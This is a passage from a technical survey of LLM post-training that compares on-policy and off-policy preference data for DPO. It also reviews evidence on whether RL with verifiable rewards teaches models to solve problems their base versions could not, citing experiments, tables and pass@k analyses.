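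Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model rarely writes answers the judge would rate highly, so it benefits most from varied data that show what the judge likes. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already writes fairly good answers and benefits most from high-quality ones.

The test for which stage a model is in uses two of the model's own answers and two from the other source for each prompt. PairRM compares each of the model's answers with each of the others. If the model's own answers win more than half the comparisons, the model is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own answers. The test used 2,000 prompts and was estimated to take about 3% of the computation of one training epoch.

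The justification starts from a hypothetical text distribution, π_G, in which an answer's log-probability serves as its reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. A data source is a better stand-in for π_G if it ranks answers as the judge does. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other source's answers. A source then agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers its own answer, so the sources can be compared by counting wins.

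At the start, Llama's own answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after a round of training on other models' answers, and its own answers were then better for the next round, as the test predicted. The test failed once, after Zephyr had trained on its own answers. Its new answers won 58% of the comparisons, yet training on other models' answers raised its score by 8.5 points, while training on its own raised it by only 5.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that Zephyr's answers were actually worse, since they won only 46% of comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. A different judge could therefore have put Zephyr in the other stage.

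They acknowledge that the stage also depends on the alternative data. The same model can be in the injection stage relative to one dataset and the fine-tuning stage relative to another. The test is therefore a practical way to choose between two data sources, but it is of little use for measuring a model's development independently of them.

Two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, lost most comparisons with other models' answers and, as predicted, did better when they trained on those answers. But the training order that worked for Zephyr does not work with every loss. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another method that trains on preference pairs, Llama's win rate rose to 28.9% after training on other models' answers, then fell to 12.7% after training on its own.

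### Separating authorship from the answers themselves

UltraFeedback answers come from several models, while Zephyr's own answers come from one. To separate the effect of this difference from the effect of who wrote the answers, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers written only by Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Data for Zephyr | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, after others' answers |
|---|---|---|
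| UltraFeedback answers from many models | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama's answers | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own answers | +5.6 | +12.5 |

Llama's answers behaved much like Zephyr's own in the first round, so authorship alone cannot explain why the UltraFeedback answers worked so much better. Average quality cannot explain it either, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's answers to UltraFeedback's chosen answers 59% of the time. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, but they measure variety by how far apart the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers move during training, which is not the same as the range of content or methods in the data.

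In the second round, training on Zephyr's own answers gave a length-controlled win rate four points higher than training on Llama's. This apparent benefit of on-policy data disappears when length is not controlled for: the two models' win rates were then 36.9% and 37.0%.

### How much the quality of the chosen answer matters

To vary quality directly, Pan and colleagues collected five answers of different quality for each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer changed the win rate by less than three points. Widening the reward gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only about one point.

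They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the trained model is exactly π_w, so it matches the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues conclude more generally that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve.

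With a smaller β, however, the formula allows the model to become much better than its chosen answers. Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones are correct, and the reference model is correct half the time. If β = 1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 1.5/0.667, or 2.25, and the policy is correct 69% of the time. If β = 0.1, the factor is 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, and the policy is almost always correct. Real training does not reach this result, but the calculation fits the delta learning experiments, in which a model improved by learning from answers no better than its own.

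The case is different when the chosen answers come from a fixed outside source and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the policy. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small β, DPO then closely resembles imitation of the chosen answers. At first, every pair has nearly the same weight, so the pushes against the rejected answers cancel on average because those answers come from the policy itself. This leaves the push towards the chosen answers and a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation. A developer who pairs a stronger model's answers with the policy's own is therefore mostly teaching the policy to imitate the stronger model.

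In another test, Pan and colleagues used data that was 10% self-generated. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Adding the model's own samples therefore did not make up for poor outside answers.

### When a stronger model writes the answers

A much stronger model can write better answers than the policy can, but they may be unlike anything the policy usually writes. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five samples per prompt from the policy with five from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A reward model picked the best and worst from each set of five to form a pair. Training on Qwen's answers worked clearly better for a lightly trained Mistral model with seven billion parameters, but slightly worse than training on the model's own answers for two models that had been trained more thoroughly.

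Wang and colleagues then combined the two sources in a single answer. Qwen wrote the first two, four or eight tokens, and the policy wrote the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Who wrote the answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 22.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% | 65.8% |
| The policy | 48.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen's first few tokens, then the policy | 50.6% | 71.9% |

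A few tokens can change an answer because every later token depends on them. In one example, a prompt asked for a particular event, and the policy refused when it answered on its own. When the answer began with "A few years ago", the policy described an event in detail. This is an example of the problem described earlier, in which a model can finish an answer that it rarely starts.

With Gemma, the average reward of the answers rose quickly over the first ten outside tokens and slowly after that, while the answers became steadily less typical of the policy. Prefixes of two to ten tokens worked best. The combined method's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tuned its prefix length and training settings but took the settings for own samples from earlier work.

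A larger model's answers are not always useful. When Athene-70B wrote all the answers, Gemma reached 57.2%, 11 points below its score with its own answers. But starting Gemma's answers with a few of Athene's tokens raised the score to 70.1%.

### Different tasks favour different sources

Li and Khashabi found almost no overall difference between training a model on its own answers and training it on other models' answers, but the choice had opposite effects on different kinds of request. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the model's own answers or UltraFeedback's. Training on its own answers gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding than training on UltraFeedback's, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain these differences.

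One possible reason is that a mathematics problem has one correct result, so a model that sometimes finds it has little need for other models' answers. People want different things from a story, and answers from many models cover more of them. But the four categories cover only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so differences of about three points are uncertain.

An equal mixture of pairs from the two sources did better than either source alone, although the total number of pairs was the same:

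| Model and prompts | Others' answers | Own answers | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

Extra variety seems to help mainly when it brings in more good answers. Li and Khashabi tried to make the model's own samples more varied by using higher sampling temperatures and prompts that asked for a different answer each time. The answers became more varied but also worse. The win rate was 26.9% at a temperature of 1, 26.2% at 3 and 21.4% with the prompts, all below the mixture's 29.4%. The mixture improved further when they kept only the best 40% of the outside pairs.

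### Forgetting

Training on new data can also damage abilities that the data do not cover. On-policy data may reduce this *forgetting* because a model changes less when it learns to favour some of its own answers than when it learns to write in an unfamiliar way. If a model comes to give only one kind of answer, which it previously gave with probability p, the KL divergence from its earlier policy is log(1/p). The divergence is 0.7 if the model keeps the better half of its answers, 4.2 if it keeps the best one in 64, and 13.8 if it adopts a style that it used once in a million answers. A larger change is more likely to disturb other abilities, though the divergence on the training prompts does not measure that damage directly.

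*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested preference training on a model's own samples in seven European languages. EuroLLM-9B and a three-billion-parameter Aya model each wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts per language, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one scored close to two standard deviations below the average, which made the pair clearly different without using the very worst answer.

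With one AI judge, both trained models beat their starting versions on open-ended requests in all seven languages. With a second judge, the gains were smaller, and the Aya model fell slightly below its starting version in Danish and English. To compare data sources, Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on the Aya model's answers and tested both versions of EuroLLM on language, knowledge and reasoning tasks. They conclude that the gains depend on which model wrote the data, not on the data's quality.

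The table averages their changes in score over the seven languages, for training on all languages together.

| Training method and data | EuroLLM-9B | Aya, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate translated example answers | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| Imitate the model's own best answers | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| Imitate the other model's best answers | −6.8 | not tested |
| DPO on the model's own pairs | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| DPO on the other model's pairs | +0.2 | not tested |

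With DPO, EuroLLM's own samples beat the Aya model's by only 0.2 points on average, and the Aya model's pairs gave better results in Danish and Italian. The Aya model was only a third of EuroLLM's size, so its answers were probably worse, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of which model wrote the samples from the effect of their quality.

Something about the Aya model's answers, or about training on them, seems to have caused the forgetting in the imitation results. EuroLLM lost 6.8 points by imitating those answers and nothing by imitating its own best answers, which alone would look like stronger evidence that own samples prevent forgetting. But the Aya model lost 7.4 points by imitating the same answers, even though it had written them.

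DPO caused almost no forgetting with either source of samples. The method may partly explain this, because it trains on the difference between two answers, so flaws they share can cancel out. However, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times higher for imitation than for DPO, which could also explain much of the gap in forgetting between the two methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation lets a model keep learning without forgetting, which supports the idea that on-policy training protects existing abilities. But self-distillation does not rank answers, so the result does not show that preference pairs must come from the model itself.

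### Why the comparisons disagree

Three of these experiments used almost the same starting model and the same collection of prompts, yet reached quite different results:

| Experiment | Judge used for training | Source of others' answers | Before DPO | Others' answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 | PairRM | many models | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Li and Khashabi, Llama 3.1 | a Skywork reward model | many models | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% |
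| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 | ArmoRM | Qwen2.5-72B | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% |

Training on own answers added 9.5 points in the first experiment, 2.9 in the second and 25.5 in the third. These gains vary far more across experiments than results for own and others' answers differ within any one experiment. The judge may explain much of this variation, since a judge whose preferences match those of the AlpacaEval judge will produce larger gains. The number of samples also matters. Sun and colleagues ranked two own answers per prompt, while Wang and colleagues took the best and worst of five, which makes the chosen answers better and widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The training settings and the version of Llama also varied, so the table cannot show which factor mattered most.

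To isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, a developer would need to match the model's own answers and other models' answers in quality and variety, rank both sets with the same judge, and tune both training runs equally. The test of Llama's answers on Zephyr comes closest to this, and most of the apparent effect of authorship disappeared in it. Good answers from other models seem most useful when the model rarely writes good ones itself. Its own samples become competitive once it writes good answers more often.

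Chat win rates also cannot show whether the model learned to do anything new. Suppose each answer from the starting model has an independent 25% chance of beating GPT-4's. If the model wrote five answers and a perfect judge picked the best, it would win 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others, but a rise from 25% to 45% could easily come from the model more often giving the best answers it could already write. Ruling this out would require the test that Li and Liu recommend, which takes many samples from the starting model on tasks with checkable answers.

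## Whether models learn to solve problems they could not solve before

The starting model, given many attempts, usually solves most of the ordinary mathematics and programming problems that the trained model solves. The clearest exceptions come from artificial tasks on which the starting model almost never succeeds.

### Testing preference training directly

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran this test on iterative DPO, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the example solutions in a training set. It then wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and an automatic check against the known answers sorted them into correct and incorrect. DPO then trained the model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

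Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or slipped. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Best round of iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.8% | 71.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 11.6% | 15.3% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 35.2% | 37.0% |

DPO worked best where the model was already fairly good. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the initial model's samples were correct. In all eight, either DPO or a mixture of DPO and imitation gave the best result. Imitating correct samples worked better in three of the other four.

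Wu, Li and Liu then collected the test problems that a later Mistral model solved with its single most likely answer and the first model did not. With up to 64 samples, the first model solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mainly helped the model select correct answers it could already generate. The commonsense questions are weak evidence for this because they are multiple-choice. The comparison also begins after the imitation stage, so it does not show what that stage added.

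Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over the rounds. To test models on unfamiliar problems, Wu, Li and Liu trained them on school mathematics and tested them on competition algebra at five levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They call this combination of higher scores and declining abilities *self-improvement reversal*.

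This measurement does not fully support their claim that DPO sacrificed harder problems. They divide the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels by the accuracy on the easiest level, so the result can rise even if accuracy improves on both. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, their measure would rise from 0.75 to 0.78.

### Why the starting model can win with more samples

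Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made a broader comparison for RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. On all six benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest starting model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Programming models and a model that solves problems containing images showed the same pattern.

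Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt while lowering it with many. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 14 or more attempts at each problem, the starting model has a higher average chance of solving a problem at least once. With 256 attempts, it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

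In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped only slightly. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its token choices were as varied as the starting model's, recovered only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

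Yue and colleagues also argue that the starting model already contains the trained model's reasoning. For two competition problems, they measured how well the starting model predicted each token of the trained model's solutions. It predicted them about as well as its own more typical solutions. This suggests the trained model's writing resembled the starting model's own, but two problems are too few to support a general conclusion. Predicting each token well also does not show how often the starting model would produce a complete solution of that kind.

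By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts. Small models can therefore learn to solve more problems, and the limit Yue and colleagues found applies to the RL methods and training lengths they tested.

### Solutions kept, gained and lost

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that much longer training can find strategies the starting model does not reach even with extensive sampling. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks, using a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the training further in a second version.

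In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues retested both versions and several other models. They recorded which questions each model solved at least once, not just how many, because a model can gain some questions and lose others without changing its total. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles.

| Model after RL | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
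|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, second version (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some gains and losses would occur even without training. If a model solves a question once in n attempts on average, a set of n attempts includes a success 63% of the time, so two sets from the same model would have different outcomes on nearly half of such questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain the first ProRL model's 36 gains and 163 losses, although it could easily explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses.

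The puzzle results support both sides of the disagreement over ProRL. On a graph-colouring task, the first version answered 96% of questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the first version answered 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it answered 30%, compared with 40%. On three other puzzles, it stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Long RL training therefore made some problems practical to solve but put more out of reach.

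Gains can also disappear during training. In another run, each checkpoint was compared with the starting model on 675 olympiad problems, with 256 attempts per problem. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems that the starting model didn't solve and lost 22 that it did. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

### Whether pass@k rewards lucky answers

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that correct answers reached without sound reasoning explain why starting models appear to catch up with trained ones.

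Wen and colleagues proposed *CoT-pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples has a correct final answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO. They used an eight-billion-parameter model to check each chain of thought several times, and reviewed some of its results on the hardest problems by hand.

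On AIME 2024 and 2025, the starting model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k but stayed behind under CoT-pass@k for every k up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the starting model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

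Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of samples with correct reasoning, α their chance of reaching the right answer, and β the chance for samples with flawed reasoning. In a large group, GRPO gives them these average advantages:

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed reasoning: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

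Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though it doesn't check the reasoning. But a correct answer reached through bad reasoning still gets a full reward. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet many of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

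Lucky answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME 2024 problems that their starting model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. The objection is strongest for difficult problems with short numerical answers. Even there, the trained model can lead under CoT-pass@k at 1,024 samples even if the starting model sometimes finds a valid solution.

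### Learning a new kind of program

Public mathematics and programming problems may resemble text the model saw in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell whether an ability is new. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DELTA, a collection of programming tasks generated from templates. One group of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it before.

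In the task studied most closely, a program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each. Its average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, given no successes in 12,800 attempts. But ordinary RL made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test, because successes were too rare.

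Sun, Cao and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising abruptly, and the final model solved every test problem.

This is much stronger evidence of a new ability than Clay and colleagues' result on an AIME problem, which their starting model already solved on 4% of attempts. The training needed a precise measure of partial progress and many more updates after that measure had stopped helping. The same method failed on a harder Manufactoria task, where the success rate stayed at zero.

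They also tested how far learned skills transfer. After training on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the model could often combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity. For several such combinations, it solved 60% to 70% of the problems, compared with almost none before training. But it still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

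### Combining skills the model already has

A model may know every part of a solution but rarely put the parts together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine them. They first trained a model on separate string transformations, such as f and g, without showing it combinations such as f(g(x)). RL then taught the model such combinations, and the skill carried over to new ones.

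Other results are less favourable. *OMEGA* (2025), a collection of mathematics tasks, reports strong gains on individual skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but little improvement on problems that combine two of them. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can join pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning.

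*Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when the supervised examples included two-part chains. It brought no improvement when the examples included no chains, although the model could do the individual calculations. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan, Chen and colleagues' result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing only those skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

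One possible explanation is that Yuan, Chen and colleagues' model had already learned to combine operations to some extent during ordinary pretraining, which includes many examples of one step feeding into another. To test this, researchers need to control what the model learns before RL.

### Practice at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. They pretrained the models on problems with two to ten operations, then used GRPO to train different models on different ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky answers could not inflate the results.

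On problems with two to ten operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches the pattern Yue and colleagues found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. The largest reported gain at pass@128 was 42%.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that RL expands what a model can do only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the practice problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. This could explain why RL seems to sharpen existing abilities on familiar mathematics but teach new abilities on unfamiliar puzzles.

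A separate experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems set in a second context, with the same arithmetic but a different story, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When these problems made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL did not teach the model to solve harder problems in that context. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. A small amount of earlier exposure was enough for these models, but they had only 100 million parameters and learned only this kind of arithmetic.

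### How a longer procedure becomes a single step

Pass@k shows whether a model succeeds but not how. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on an artificial language in which they could check every step. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters, and the task is to reduce a long string to one letter. They pretrained the model only on single-rule steps, then used RL to reward it for ending with the right letter.

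The model had 256 tokens for each answer, too few to apply one rule at a time on any level but the easiest. The starting model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained model reliably solved such problems with 16 attempts.

The model did this by combining steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in a single step. Such shortcuts became common only late in training, and the model used them more often than the original rules after about 12,500 updates. It also increasingly reused shortcuts it had already found. RL did not have to teach the model the underlying rules. With a higher token limit, the starting model might also have solved some of these problems by applying the rules one at a time.

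A model trained to imitate its own successful answers improved faster at first but then stopped. It made many invalid shortcuts, because it copied everything in an answer that happened to end correctly. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose n of G answers succeed, and a particular shortcut appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain it gives a total proportional to

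$$\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G-n}$$

For example, an invalid shortcut might appear in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures. Imitating the successes would teach the model the shortcut, since half of them contain it. GRPO would make the shortcut less likely, because it appears in 75% of failures but only 50% of successes.

What the model could learn also depended on the order of steps in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave two models about the same total number of string-shortening steps, but in one model's data these steps more often followed one another. Only that model readily developed shortcuts during RL.

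They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logical circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels where a step-by-step solution did not fit. The starting model rarely solved any of these problems with 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine test circuits, the trained model also correctly used one simplification that neither the examples nor the RL problems had required.

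### Whole solutions, known parts and missing parts

Qu (2026) proposes in *Primitives and Paths* that the disagreement comes from testing models in different starting conditions. If complete solutions already appear in the model's samples, RL makes them more frequent. If the model knows the parts but rarely combines them, it must first find some complete solutions. If it lacks some of the parts, it may need other training before RL can help.

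Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds, and an answer earned a reward only if every step was correct.

Three small models received different supervised training and then went through the same RL procedure. The table shows their pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after RL. The results after RL are averages over three runs.

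| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, 300 combined examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
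| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

After training on each operation separately, all three models performed both almost perfectly, but none solved a problem combining the two in 64 attempts. Two of the models did not improve at all with RL.

Gemma did improve, perhaps because RL had a few correct solutions to reinforce. Its training records show that before RL, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, although it had solved none of the test problems. A model that fails every test problem may therefore still have abilities that training can reinforce.

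Whether a starting model produced any complete solutions predicted well whether RL would improve it. RL improved all nine starting models that solved at least one test problem, but only one of the nine that solved none. In most of these cases pass@64 rose substantially, so RL brought many more problems into effective support than the starting model had solved.

Qu also proposes that knowledge of the parts matters separately, but this has less support. The models that learned one operation and then saw 300 combined examples failed almost every test of the second operation on its own, so by Qu's measure they lacked a necessary part. Yet they used that operation successfully inside combined solutions and improved with RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the parts predicts anything beyond what can be learned from complete solutions.

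The proposal still explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems the starting model could already solve with enough attempts, so RL had little new to add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found larger gains just beyond that range, where successes were rare but did occur. *Select and Improve* and Yuan, Chen and colleagues may report different results because only the model in the second study sometimes combined skills before RL, but neither experiment tests that directly.

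### What carries over to a fallible judge

Only Wu, Li and Liu used DPO in these experiments, and they judged responses against an answer key. The others used RL with automatic checks. None of the experiments tested whether preference pairs ranked by a person or a reward model can teach a model to solve new problems, so conclusions about such pairs have to be inferred from what the methods have in common.

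Unlike an automatic check, a reward model can still rank answers when none succeeds, so its scores might act like the partial credit in DELTA. But with partial credit alone, almost every program in DELTA remained incomplete, and the model mastered the task only after training switched to an exact test. Many tasks that developers use preference training for, such as writing essays, have no exact test.

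The benefit of comparing successes with failures should carry over more directly. If DPO pairs a random success with a random failure, its first update, like GRPO's, strengthens or weakens a shortcut according to the difference between its frequency in successes and in failures. Random judging errors weaken this effect. If 20% of the pairs are mislabeled, the −0.25 in the earlier example shrinks to −0.15. A judge that consistently favors the invalid shortcut is more harmful, because it can make the update strengthen the shortcut.

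A judge's errors matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's answers are correct, 96% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 0.1% are correct, that share falls to 9%, and training would mostly reinforce mistakes. An imperfect judge may therefore work well on familiar problems but fail on those at the limit of the model's ability, where RL with exact checks produced its largest gains.

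Training length is another untested difference. The DELTA model drew fresh samples at each of about 450 steps before its sudden improvement, while iterative DPO usually resamples only a few times. The plateau that Wu, Li and Liu saw after four or five rounds does not rule out later progress. But with a fallible judge, errors can also build up further over more rounds.

Wu, Li and Liu showed that variety falls during DPO even when the labels are accurate. They did not report how many problems their later models could solve with 64 attempts, so it remains unclear whether DPO also leaves models unable to solve problems they could solve before, as RL did in *The Invisible Leash*.

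## Ways to bring missing behaviour into the samples

If a good answer almost never appears in a model's samples, ranking more samples is a slow way to find it. A developer can instead add an instruction to the prompt, make better use of the model's rare good answers, train it on easier tasks, or give it a few complete solutions from elsewhere. The solutions bring in more from outside the model than the instruction, which is only a sentence or two long.

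### Sampling under an added instruction

Changing how a prompt asks a question can make a rare answer common. Suppose only a symmetry argument solves a problem. Given the bare problem, the model tries symmetry on 0.2% of attempts and succeeds on half of those, so its chance of a correct answer, p, is 0.001. If the prompt also suggests looking for a symmetry, the model tries one on 60% of attempts, and p rises to 0.3. With 16 samples from the bare prompt, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1.6%. If two of the 16 samples come from the prompt with the suggestion, the chance is 52%.

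The developer deletes the suggestion from the prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the problem alone, so that it will later solve such problems without the suggestion. Researchers call this step *context distillation*.

In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) prompted a model to try different strategies on mathematics problems. Two Claude models proposed general strategies, and the researchers kept five as instructions, based on how many training problems they helped Qwen3-4B solve. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, five with one instruction each and three with none. RL trained the model on these answers using the prompts that had produced them, and a second loss trained it to imitate its correct answers when the instruction was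 removed from the prompt.

Over five runs with Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 20.1% to 25.6%, compared with 24.4% for ordinary RL. Without the imitation step, the advantage over ordinary RL was about half a percentage point and could be due to chance. In a single run that also imitated incorrect answers, accuracy was 12.9% lower, in relative terms, than with ordinary RL.

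The table shows results on 120 competition problems, with and without the instructions in the prompt.

| Training and prompt | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@256 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
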